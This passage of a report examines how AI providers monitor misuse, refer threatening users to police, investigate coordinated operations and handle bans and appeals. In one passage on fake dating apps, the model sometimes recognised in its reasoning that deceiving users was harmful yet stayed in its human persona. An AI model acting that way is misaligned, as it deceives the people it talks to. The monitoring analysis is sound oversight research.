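Detection may have failed later, on the second account. Press reports in the autumn of 2026 alleged that ChatGPT had discussed violence with her in much more detail than OpenAI had disclosed. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covers one report, which describes violent conversations in the months before the attack. An earlier report did not describe its sources, according to *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026). If the allegations are right, the classifiers may have missed conversations like the ones they had caught in June,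 or scored them too low for human review.

The failure in June was one of judgement, and it may have come from the test as much as from the people applying it. The attack took place eight months after the ban, so in June it was not imminent in the ordinary sense of the word. A reviewer who applied the old test strictly could have been sure that this user was dangerous and still not have referred her. More reviewers or a better classifier would not have changed that. The new criteria require less evidence of a plan but keep the word "imminent", and it is still unclear what OpenAI would do about a user who seems likely to attack somebody next year.

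Keeping a banned user out is a separate problem, because it depends on linking a new account to the old one. The ban and the decision not to refer her to the police also made each other worse, because OpenAI closed the conversation that had alarmed its staff and nobody else knew there was anything to watch. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the company seemed to be limiting its own risk while leaving the user free to go to another chatbot. One of the threat assessors said that people often get around a ban and carry on.

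A referral might not have prevented the shooting. The police had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns, and had once removed guns that they later returned, though she used different guns in the attack. Officers who saw the messages might have realised that the danger was growing, or they might have treated them as one more report among many. O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would refer the same account today is of limited use, because everyone now knows how the case ended. We can't infer from it how many users who wrote similar things but never hurt anybody the company would also refer.

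### Referrals since the shooting

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It said that they were helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that it gave no figure for any earlier quarter. It also didn't disclose which countries received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, or how many led to an arrest. The total is about two a day, or one referral in the quarter for every five million of OpenAI's roughly one billion users. That could mean that OpenAI is very selective or that it misses many cases, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

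The company linked to news reports of two cases. One was a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, not ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, it is a serious gap, because a threat written in response to a model's prompting may mean something different from one the user volunteered.

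Anthropic reported at least two users in the same period. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) draws on press accounts of both. On a Friday afternoon in August, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive. The company notified the San Francisco police at nine the following Tuesday morning and banned him. He said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested or charged him.

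On 26 September, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and wrote the next night that she had a new gun. Software flagged the messages, an employee reviewed them, and Anthropic told the police. She now faces a felony charge for making a written threat. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) says she apparently did not know that employees could read it.

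Anthropic had good reason to worry about both messages, but neither case shows how accurate its referrals are. The Florida woman is charged with making the threat, so even a conviction would not prove that she meant to carry it out. The San Francisco man may have been dangerous even though he is free. The call to the police came three and a half days after his message, which is also hard to reconcile with an imminent danger, though it isn't public when the flag reached a reviewer. Brinsa mainly objects that Anthropic has published what it may do without explaining who decides, how quickly, or at what threshold.

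OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not committed to including referrals by country or their outcomes. A useful report would include how many cases reviewers escalated, how many they referred to the police, and what the police concluded about each referral.

### Legal duties to report

In June 2026, Canada's government responded to the shooting by introducing Bill C-34. According to The Logic, an expert panel had considered requiring AI companies to report imminent threats. The bill would instead create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP.

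The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that somebody will kill or seriously injure another person. This is a lower standard than OpenAI's, since the risk need not be imminent and suspicion is enough. But the bill wouldn't require companies to search for such content. If a chatbot user expressed an intention to commit suicide or hurt someone, the service would have to interrupt the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.

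Canada's Bill C-34 exempts the private messaging features of social media services from its duties, but has no such exemption for private conversations with chatbots. The bill would also require chatbot companies to disclose any criteria they use for telling the RCMP about dangerous conversations, according to the Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, which opposes these parts of the bill.

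None of this is in force. In November, experts were still urging members of Parliament to pass the bill, The Canadian Press reported in *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). If the bill passes, the government must still set up the commission, and the commission must consult the public on its regulations, according to *Bill C-34* (2026), a summary by the law firm Torys.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a company that hosts users' content to promptly tell the authorities if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unsettled whether a private chat with an assistant counts as hosted content. US federal law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material but imposes no general duty to report threats of violence.

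### What happened when platforms reported in bulk

The best evidence of what happens when companies send the police many reports comes from the United States, where the law requires companies to report child abuse material. The reports go to the CyberTipline, which is run by a nonprofit, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, that passes them to police forces around the world. The CyberTipline received about 36 million reports in 2023, mostly from social media and messaging companies, though AI providers now file them too.

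Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford interviewed 66 people who work with this system for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024). Police officers said they could not keep up with the reports and struggled to pick out the urgent cases. Two reports may look almost identical even though one would lead to a child who is being abused now and the other would lead nowhere. Platforms often made this worse by leaving out information that would have helped officers identify a suspect or victim.

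Human review also matters legally, because under US court rulings on unreasonable searches, police may need a warrant to open a file that nobody at the company has looked at. Automatic reporting can therefore produce more reports while making each one slower for police to use.

National police figures give some idea of how many reports are usable. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports through this route in 2024 and found that about 48% did not involve a crime under German law. Irish police received 4,192 reports in 2020, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. The police confirmed that 852 contained child abuse material and considered 409 actionable, about 10% of the total. At least 471 were of innocent material, such as pictures of children playing on a beach.

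The two countries measured different things. A report can concern a real crime and still not be actionable, for instance because nobody can trace the suspect, so the low Irish figure doesn't mean that 90% of the people reported were innocent. But even with material that is usually illegal to possess, police could not use a large share of what companies sent them.

Kashmir Hill described one of these mistakes in the *New York Times* in August 2022. It involved a father in San Francisco whom the newspaper called Mark. In February 2021 his young son had a painful swelling in the genital area, and a nurse asked the parents to send photographs before a video appointment. Mark took them on his phone, which copied them to his Google account, and Google's software flagged them as abuse material. Google shut down his account two days after he took the pictures, and it also reported him.

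The San Francisco police obtained warrants for Mark's searches, messages, photographs and location history. The investigator concluded that there had been no crime, but could not reach Mark to tell him because Google had closed his email and phone service. Mark later sent Google the police report that cleared him, but the company still refused to restore his account.

Human reviewers can correct only the mistakes they have enough information to recognise. Google's staff check images like Mark's before the company reports them, but a reviewer who saw only the photographs would have had little reason to think they were taken for a doctor. A reviewer at an AI company who reads a violent passage without knowing that it comes from a novel is in much the same position.

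The comparison with violent chats has limits. An abuse image is usually evidence of a crime in itself, but a violent conversation often isn't, so police would probably find an even smaller share of chat reports usable if companies sent them as freely. Companies are currently more selective. People investigate each case before OpenAI makes its 200 referrals a quarter, and that number is unlikely to overwhelm any police force. The CyberTipline is better evidence of what might happen if a law punished companies for failing to report but not for reporting too much.

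### Predicting rare violence among a billion users

Suppose an assistant has a billion users, and 100 of them, or one in ten million, will commit a serious attack in the next year after revealing something about it in their chats. The table shows invented results for three referral thresholds, treating the software and the reviewers as one system.

| Threshold | Attackers referred, of 100 | Other users referred | Referrals that concern an attacker |
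|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 100,000 | 0.08% |
| Middle | 50 | 5,000 | 1% |
| High | 20 | 780 | 2.5% |

The system in this example is very accurate, referring only one harmless user in 10,000 even at the low threshold. But attackers are so rare that, at every threshold, more than 97% of the people it refers are harmless. For half of its referrals to be correct at the low threshold, it could refer only 80 harmless people out of a billion.

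The high threshold produces 800 referrals a year, about the same as OpenAI's recent pace, and misses 80 of the 100 attackers. A provider could therefore refer 200 people a quarter, choose them carefully, and still fail to report most of the users who go on to kill. Apart from OpenAI's pace, all the numbers are made up, so they don't show that OpenAI misses 80% of attackers.

A referral is useful only if the police can act on it. If they prevent one attack for every four attackers referred, referrals prevent 20 attacks a year at the low threshold, 12.5 at the middle one and 5 at the high one. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one prevents 7.5 more attacks and exposes 4,220 more harmless people to the police, or about 560 for each additional attack prevented. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one also prevents 7.5 more attacks, but exposes about 12,700 more harmless people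 for each. Somebody could reasonably support the first change and oppose the second.

The example is too harsh in one respect, because it counts everyone who doesn't commit an attack as a mistake. Some of those people would be stalking a former partner or close to suicide, and a visit might help them. Others would have planned an attack and changed their minds, and the police couldn't reliably tell them from people who had only been joking.

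### The dispute over the referral threshold

The main argument for a lower reporting threshold is that a chat usually has no bystanders, so if the provider's reviewers don't report it, there may be no other warning. After mass shootings, it often emerges that several people had each known of a different warning sign. Reviewers who wait for complete evidence will rarely find it in a chat, but the police may already know of the other signs.

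In the Tumbler Ridge case, however, the police already held several pieces of information, and more information doesn't help an agency that can't act on what it has. Michael German, a former FBI agent and a civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms", and that the police have also mishandled many of the reports they received. Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian expert on cybersecurity law, considers reporting every suspicion "just not workable", according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026).

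If each report took five hours, the low threshold in the example would require only about 280 full-time police officers worldwide. The harm to the 100,000 harmless people is a more serious problem. OpenAI cited the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause as one reason for its caution. In some places, a police visit to a person in a mental-health crisis can end in a death, and in others the police may be more interested in the user's politics or sexuality than in the threat. A provider that serves the whole world therefore needs a higher threshold in some countries than in others.

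Fear of being reported may also lead people to hide their thoughts or switch to an open-weight model, and the provider would then miss the warning signs and lose the chance to calm them down. The woman in Florida apparently didn't realise that anyone could read her messages, which suggests that many users haven't thought about this yet. Each publicised arrest makes it more likely that they will.

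Other critics care less about how high the threshold is than about who sets it. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that "the only people looking at safety systems" also make money from them. A threat assessor in American law enforcement told Mother Jones that organisations talk themselves out of reporting because they fear being wrong. Since the lawsuits, though, companies have at least as much reason to fear failing to report, and a company that wants to protect itself could start referring anyone who sounds angry to the police. Outside rules might restrain both tendencies, but only if they define when not to report as well as when to report.

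Some of the disagreement arises because calling the police and doing nothing seem to be the only choices. A company could also send uncertain cases to a threat assessment team that includes mental health professionals, and the team could look for other information before involving the police. The company could suggest a crisis line, alert parents or pause an account on weaker evidence than it would need for a police referral, since a mistake would do less damage. OpenAI also plans to let adults name a trusted contact it can notify. These options would help when a user is frightening but has no evident plan, which is the situation OpenAI's staff believed they faced in June 2025. They would do little about someone who has hidden his intentions from everyone he knows, or about an attack that begins three minutes after the last message.

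## Investigations of organised misuse

Unlike a person who threatens somebody, usually in plain words and from one account, organised groups spread their work over many accounts, and much of what they type looks like office work, such as translating a message or shortening an article. Providers employ investigators to find these groups, who often start from one suspicious account and look for others connected to it. Providers publish some of the results as threat reports, which describe organised misuse they found and stopped. Social media platforms did this kind of work first, and AI companies have copied much of their method.

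### Takedowns on social media

Platforms use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for a group running many accounts together while hiding who controls them. An operator might create a hundred accounts that appear to belong to ordinary citizens and have them all praise the same politician for a week. Each post may be legal, and even true, so a moderator who reads only one has no reason to remove it. Platforms instead treat the deception as the violation and remove the whole network.

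Researchers know little about how well these takedowns work. The Carnegie Endowment (2021), a US think tank, published a systematic review by Princeton researchers and concluded that there was little rigorous, independent research on any measure against influence operations. Platforms rarely reveal the results of their internal studies. Carnegie's *Countering Disinformation Key Takeaways* compares ten policies and rates the removal of inauthentic networks as modestly effective, but rates what is known about it as limited. According to Carnegie's *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024), one reason to expect only modest results is that there are now so many platforms that no single company's actions have much effect.

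The number of accounts a platform removes doesn't show how many people would otherwise have seen their posts. An operator's own records provide some rare evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model in late 2025 to polish progress reports on covert campaigns. One campaign attacked Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister, and by the user's count platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. The user's unit had also made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts received more than 300 shares or comments. The audience may have been small because of takedowns or because the posts were dull.

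### From a lead to a network

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators get leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. They then work out what the user was doing and, if they have enough evidence, who the user is. They ban the accounts, use what they learned to improve the company's classifiers, and share some of it with governments and other companies.

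A request that a classifier has blocked can still be a useful lead. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from May 2026, when the company's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The classifier had also blocked all the related exchanges, but the research was to take place at a military institute, and investigators looked further. They found a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

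Investigators connect accounts by looking for things they share. Anthropic traced about 70 seemingly independent news websites to a single Claude account because the operator hosted them all in the same place. Timing also linked the sites. The operator had registered all the web addresses within ten weeks, and one day in September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes. Payment details can link accounts too, which may be why people who open thousands of accounts to copy Claude's abilities use virtual cards.

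Similar prompts can also suggest that accounts are linked. One person in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce invented political news, but used a program that always requested the same batch of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 picture descriptions. Anthropic connected several users to an exiled Iranian opposition group, although they shared no account infrastructure, partly because they all worked from the same written playbook.

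Some users also reveal who they are. People at Iranian state propaganda institutions hid their location and registered with foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their employers and jobs in their chats with Claude. A few workers in a Cambodian scam network asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

Accounts can match by chance. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and any two unrelated accounts have a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching on each of three features, such as the week they signed up, their network and the wording of their prompts. If the features are independent, the chance that two accounts match on all three is one in a billion. But a million accounts make about 500 billion pairs, so about 500 pairs would match by chance. Real features are not independent, since colleagues at an honest company may share a network, a payment card and a set of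 prompts. Investigators therefore need evidence of misuse as well as evidence of a link.

Even when a company links accounts correctly, users who did nothing harmful with theirs can lose access because of their connection to somebody else. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were writing software for attack drones. Eight of the nine had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Anthropic's policy in its weapons cases was to ban every account it could link to the people involved, so it presumably banned those eight too. The policy is reasonable, because the group could otherwise have moved its drone work to another of its accounts.

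### Patterns across accounts

Asking Claude for a short article about cheap flights that includes certain search terms is normal marketing, and a classifier that flagged such requests would produce many false positives. If hundreds of accounts ask for similar articles that follow the same formula, somebody is probably filling the web with spam. Tamkin and colleagues found a network like this using Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping summaries of conversations. The automated accounts used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines, and Anthropic banned them.

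This kind of search is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. But their published results excluded business customers and developers, and some of the largest operations use developer access.

One example is a studio in China that built more than 20 dating apps. Most of the people on them were personas played by Claude, although the studio advertised the service as fully human. Its instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange showed that customers were paying to keep talking or that they didn't know they were talking to software. Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

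To solve this problem, investigators had to connect the conversations to what the studio told its customers in app stores and advertisements. A better classifier for single exchanges would probably not have solved it.

### Eight published cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's February report covers eight types and cases of misuse. OpenAI then published two shorter reports, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) in June and *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) in July. The table compares eight operations from these four reports.

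| Operation | Published by | How the company first noticed it | Known duration | What the model had done | Other tools used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion | Anthropic | Not disclosed | About three weeks on one stolen key | Helped criminals break into companies and copy data | Rented servers, Telegram |
| Fake dating apps | Anthropic | Not disclosed | At least two weeks | Sent about 2.36 million messages | Other companies' AI models |
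| Cambodian scam network | OpenAI | Lead from WhatsApp | Not disclosed | Wrote and translated messages, made images of forged documents | WhatsApp, Telegram |
| Pro-Russian articles in Africa | OpenAI | Lead from Meta | Not disclosed | Wrote articles that news sites published | Google's Gemini, Facebook |
| Political posts in Kenya | Anthropic | Tip from OpenAI | Not disclosed | Wrote posts in batches of 50 | OpenAI's services, X |
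| About 70 fake news sites | Anthropic | Its own investigations in the region | Probably several months | Wrote and rewrote articles | X |
| Posts against US tariffs | OpenAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Wrote comments and drew cartoons | X |
| Phone surveillance in Mali | Anthropic | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Helped build software to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | AI models on local machines |

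The first case shows how hard it can be to tell an attacker from a customer. Anthropic suspects that the attackers were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. While breaking into one company, they stole an access key, the secret code that lets a customer's software use Claude, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim's account was charged, and the victim would have looked responsible for the attacks, so banning the account's owner would have punished the wrong party.

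Three weeks is also a long time compared with the attacks themselves. In one of its other break-ins, the group went from first access to large-scale data theft within hours. An investigation that takes weeks may still prevent later attacks, but it comes too late to stop one that takes hours.

Anthropic says it stopped the fake news sites early, before they had built a real audience. Most of the articles did draw little response from readers. But the operator had set up the sites in mid-2025, and Anthropic's report covers only operations it stopped from December onwards, so the sites ran for months. By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

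Most of the reports don't give the date of the first violation or the date of the ban. Without both, outsiders can't calculate how long a provider usually takes to notice an operation, which would be one of the best measures of its monitoring. The reports give somewhat more information about where leads came from. Of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report, the company found seven through its own detection or investigations and two through outside tips. Its surveillance cases generally don't include this information.

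### Leads shared between companies

All eight operations depended on more than one company's services, and no company could see everything. Companies can fill in some of what the others miss by sharing information, as WhatsApp did when it gave OpenAI a lead. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the lead contained, but a tip from a messaging service can partly make up for the user reports that AI providers lack.

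The lead exposed a network that probably worked from Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. Its members posed as lovers, investment experts, gambling companies and police officers. They also used ChatGPT for administration, and these chats mentioned workers' debts, fines, apparent detention and attempts to escape. Some of the people typing the scam messages may therefore have been trafficked. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed information to other companies and the authorities. In a case like this, telling the authorities may matter more than the ban, because a ban does not free captive workers.

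AI companies also share leads with each other. OpenAI told Anthropic that someone who had apparently broken its rules before was active again. Anthropic then found a Claude account being used to write political posts for Kenya and make them look like spontaneous opinion. The account was also used to advertise shops with the same template. Anthropic also warned Apple and Google about the dating apps, and told other AI companies how the studio was using their models.

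Outside researchers contribute too. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, told Anthropic about a network in the Central African Republic. A Russian speaker there was using Claude to produce material for a radio station that the group had founded. The project also confirmed the identities of people in the network, which Anthropic might have struggled to do from account data.

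Companies can share leads such as web addresses, account names and network details without exposing much private text from conversations. But sharing can also spread one company's mistake to others. If several companies ban a person because the first one did, that person may have to appeal to each of them without knowing where the error began. A company that receives a lead should therefore find its own evidence before it acts, as Anthropic did in Kenya.

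### The analysis of 832 banned accounts

Threat reports describe a few operations in detail. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) instead looked for trends across 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. Anthropic banned more than 832 over this period, but Guru and colleagues analysed only those with enough detail. They summarised each account's activity, then matched the techniques in the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques.

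They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together three factors: how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Security teams often multiply such factors, but then the score is zero if any one factor is zero. A user who had built working malware but had no known victim would appear to pose no risk. Addition gives that user a score above zero, but the score measures how concerning a case is, not the probability of a successful attack.

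| Finding | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Used Claude to develop malware | 560 of 832 (67.3%) |
| Used Claude to move through a network after breaking in | 54 of 832 (6.5%) |
| Medium risk or higher, first six months | 33.5% |
| Medium risk or higher, second six months | 56.1% |

The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to how dangerous it was. The typical account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. A state-sponsored spying campaign that received the maximum score used 30. It stood out because its operators had built a system in which Claude carried out many stages of an attack with little human direction. A monitor that counts suspicious techniques could therefore miss the most dangerous users and flag low-risk ones.

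Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. This effect could be large. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 attackers are dangerous, and that these numbers stay the same all year. In the first half of the year, the provider catches 20% of the dangerous attackers and 10% of the others, so 200 of the 1,100 accounts it catches are dangerous, or 18%. It then improves its detection and catches 50% of the dangerous attackers, but still 10% of the others. Now 500 of the 1,400 accounts it catches are dangerous, or 36%, about double the earlier share.

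The risk scores also draw on Anthropic's classifiers, so changes to the classifiers could change the scores. There is still some reason to think the rise was partly real. Guru and colleagues found more activity that follows a break-in, such as looking for accounts inside a company's network, and somewhat less phishing. This is consistent with models becoming more capable, but it doesn't rule out a change in which accounts the investigators found or could describe well enough to include.

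### Missing cases and uncertain effects

Companies choose which investigations to publish, so the published cases help show what kinds of misuse are possible but not how common they are. Anthropic acknowledges that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and calls them the most notable and novel it has found. If a third of the published cases involve a particular country, that may reflect where investigators looked, which languages they read or which stories seemed most important.

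A company's interests may also affect which campaigns it reports on. OpenAI's June report covers Chinese campaigns against American data centres and tariffs, and related accounts that spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT data. OpenAI found little or no response to most of the posts and gave the activity the lowest of six ratings on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. It argued that the campaigns still mattered because they showed what Chinese operators were trying to do. That may be right, but OpenAI was also a target and might not have devoted a whole report to an equally unsuccessful campaign against another industry.

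The reports also leave out investigations in which the suspicion proved wrong, so outsiders can't estimate what share of leads are correct. Anthropic does report that when it searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A rule that treated any connection to these institutions as misuse would therefore have been wrong most of the time.

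Reports omit undetected operations, but providers could roughly estimate how many there are by comparing lists of the operations they have found. Suppose one company finds 40 operations that use both its services and a rival's, the rival finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The first company has found 20 of the rival's 50, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all such operations, the total is about 100. The two companies have found 70 between them, so about 30 remain undetected. This method works only if the companies search independently, without exchanging tips beforehand. The estimate will also be too low if the most careful groups escape both companies.

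It is even harder to tell how much harm a ban prevents. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, and about two weeks later the same user asked the model to edit a progress report. The refusal may have delayed the operators, but they evidently had other ways to do the work, and the user's reports mentioned Chinese models running on local machines. OpenAI also learned much of what it knows about the wider operation because the user kept using the account. A provider may therefore learn more by waiting to ban an account, but it risks helping the user in the meantime.

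In Mali, the ban stopped a consultant from using Claude to develop the surveillance system further. Anthropic acknowledges that the state could still use the system, because the consultant had already delivered software that ran without Claude. The word "disrupted" in a threat report can therefore mean anything from ending an operation to taking away one of its tools.

Some operations may hardly need an AI assistant. A Russian-linked user had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, received more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, received 57. OpenAI concluded that the size of the account's following probably mattered more than the use of AI. If so, banning the user from ChatGPT while the large X account stays up might make little difference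 to how many people see its posts.

The most successful influence operation that OpenAI has reported also used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork, in this case internal reports to a superior. In October 2026 OpenAI banned the Russian operators, who ran a fake research centre in Latin America, and gave the case the second-highest rating on the Breakout Scale, which it had never given before, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Much of the centre's published material was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

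Losing ChatGPT probably did little to reduce what the centre could publish. But Huo (2026) writes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the internal reports revealed campaigns nobody had publicly attributed to Russia before. Exposure may have done more damage than the ban, because local employees and editors could now find out who they had been helping.

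The reported harm is uncertain because much of the evidence comes from the offenders. Scammers may exaggerate their takings to impress a manager, and propagandists may exaggerate their reach to keep their funding. OpenAI repeatedly warns that it can't verify such figures. A platform could provide better evidence by counting a network's posts in the weeks before and after an AI provider bans the network's accounts. But to measure the effect of that ban alone, the platform would have to leave the network's fake accounts on the platform running while it counted, which would be hard to justify if they were defrauding people.

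## Bans and appeals

Investigations and repeated flags both lead to a decision about an account. A user banned by mistake loses the assistant and often years of stored work, and can recover them only if the company explains the ban and somebody reads the appeal. Platforms have published a great deal about how often appeals succeed, but AI providers have published much less, and their few figures are easy to misread.

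### Penalties and notices

The lightest penalty is a warning. In its European transparency report for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's violations and sends messages warning that the account may be terminated. Anthropic warns API customers when violations across their account pass a threshold, so a developer may get a warning because of what its customers typed.

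OpenAI can also restrict part of the service while leaving the account open. It can stop a user from sharing a conversation, disable a link the user has already shared, or remove a customised chatbot from its public store. If a user repeatedly misuses one service, OpenAI may block them from only that service. The choice depends on how serious the violation is and on the user's record. Uploading child sexual abuse material is enough for OpenAI to terminate an account.

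A suspension closes an account for a set time or until someone reviews it, and a ban closes it permanently. Published counts don't always follow these definitions. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions of the service, so some of the "suspended" users never lost access. Anthropic can put a whole organisation on hold because of unusual activity, even if a member's own account is in good standing. That member can ask for a review.

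Users often complain about the notice as much as the penalty. *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes sudden ChatGPT bans that several people reported in early November 2026. One user, who paid $200 a month and had joined OpenAI's access programme for security work, saw an error code at login but received no email. The user guessed that the cause was a VPN, which makes a person appear to be somewhere else. OpenAI told another user that their account was connected to one it had already closed. The user denied having a second account, and OpenAI rejected the appeal in about an hour.

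OpenAI gave no overall explanation or count, and some of these users may have broken the rules. But even if innocent, the first user could not have written a good appeal, because there was no accusation to answer. The second user knew what to deny, but it is hard to prove that one doesn't own an account.

### Documented wrongful bans

Companies have admitted a few mistakes. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI banned a security researcher known as @log4j for "Cyber Abuse", cutting off his access to about $500 of credit. He had been using its models to study the software in his own Samsung television, and had published some of the work two days earlier. During the ban, an OpenAI researcher said that the company had never prohibited reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by taking it apart) and that the line was hard to draw. *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (新智元, 2026) reports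 that OpenAI restored the account after 11 days and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. The ban was therefore wrong even under OpenAI's own rules, unlike many of the refusals that security professionals complain about.

A wrongful ban can halt work across a whole company. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off Belo, a firm whose roughly 60 employees relied on Claude's connections to their other software and on their past conversations. The notice cited a breach of the usage policy without specifying the rule or the conduct, and Belo could appeal only through a web form. It regained access after 15 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that the only apparent explanation was a false positive.

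One fault can also affect many accounts at once. OpenAI announced on its status page that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended", and then restored them. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026) dates the announcement to 5 June, about two hours after OpenAI began investigating. OpenAI didn't say how many accounts were affected. Some users believe a similar wave happened on 25 June, but OpenAI's notice for that day, *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026), is about subscriptions and doesn't mention bans.

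After the June mistake, a user called Madbaron (2026) complained in *Banned for no reason, terrible support* that an immediate appeal had failed, while people who waited got their accounts back. OpenAI's staff replied that this ban came a day before the larger event and that a specialised team had reviewed it by hand. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Support staff also confirmed that they cannot reverse a final appeal decision or start a second review. If a reviewer rejects an appeal before the company discovers a fault, that rule could keep an innocent user banned after the fault is fixed.

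Both @log4j and Belo's chief executive had complained publicly and drawn a lot of attention. Their cases may have been unusually clear, or the attention may have got them a faster and better review. If attention helped, the known cases make the appeal system look better than it is for people with no audience.

The more work people keep inside an assistant, the more they lose when they are banned. One user, in *Sudden OpenAI Account Ban with No Explanation*, described losing customised chatbots, years of conversations, and workflows built for clients. Nobody has verified this story, but the losses are plausible, and others reported losing notes and diaries in November. A social media ban can be just as painful because it may cut people off from friends or customers, but an assistant ban is more like losing a computer and the files on it.

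A provider can reduce this harm without deciding who is innocent by letting banned users export their data. Anthropic lets them log in to do this, though it may restrict what they can take depending on the violation. A novelist can then recover a manuscript while the appeal is pending. Some restrictions are justified, since a fraudster's export might contain the phishing kit, but most of what people keep in an assistant has nothing to do with the ban.

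### Appeal rights in European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users three kinds of protection.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a company that hosts users' content to tell them why it restricted that content or their account. The company must say what the restriction is, which facts and which rule or law it relied on, whether it used automation, and how the user can challenge the decision. The main exception is for high-volume deceptive commercial content, so the company doesn't have to write to every spam account. Where the article applies, a message that mentioned only an unspecified breach of the usage policy would fall well short of this standard.

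Article 20 requires an online platform to let users complain to it free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and the platform may not leave the answer to software alone. A rejection within an hour can comply, since a person can read a short case in ten minutes, but the user has no way to check whether a person was involved.

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users take a dispute with a platform to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform pays most of the cost and must engage in good faith, but it isn't bound by the body's decision. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, counts nine such bodies in eight countries.

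These rights fit assistants badly because the law imposes different duties on different types of service. Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public. A customised chatbot in OpenAI's store looks like public content, but a private conversation does not. Even Article 17 may not cover a private chat, since it applies only to hosted content.

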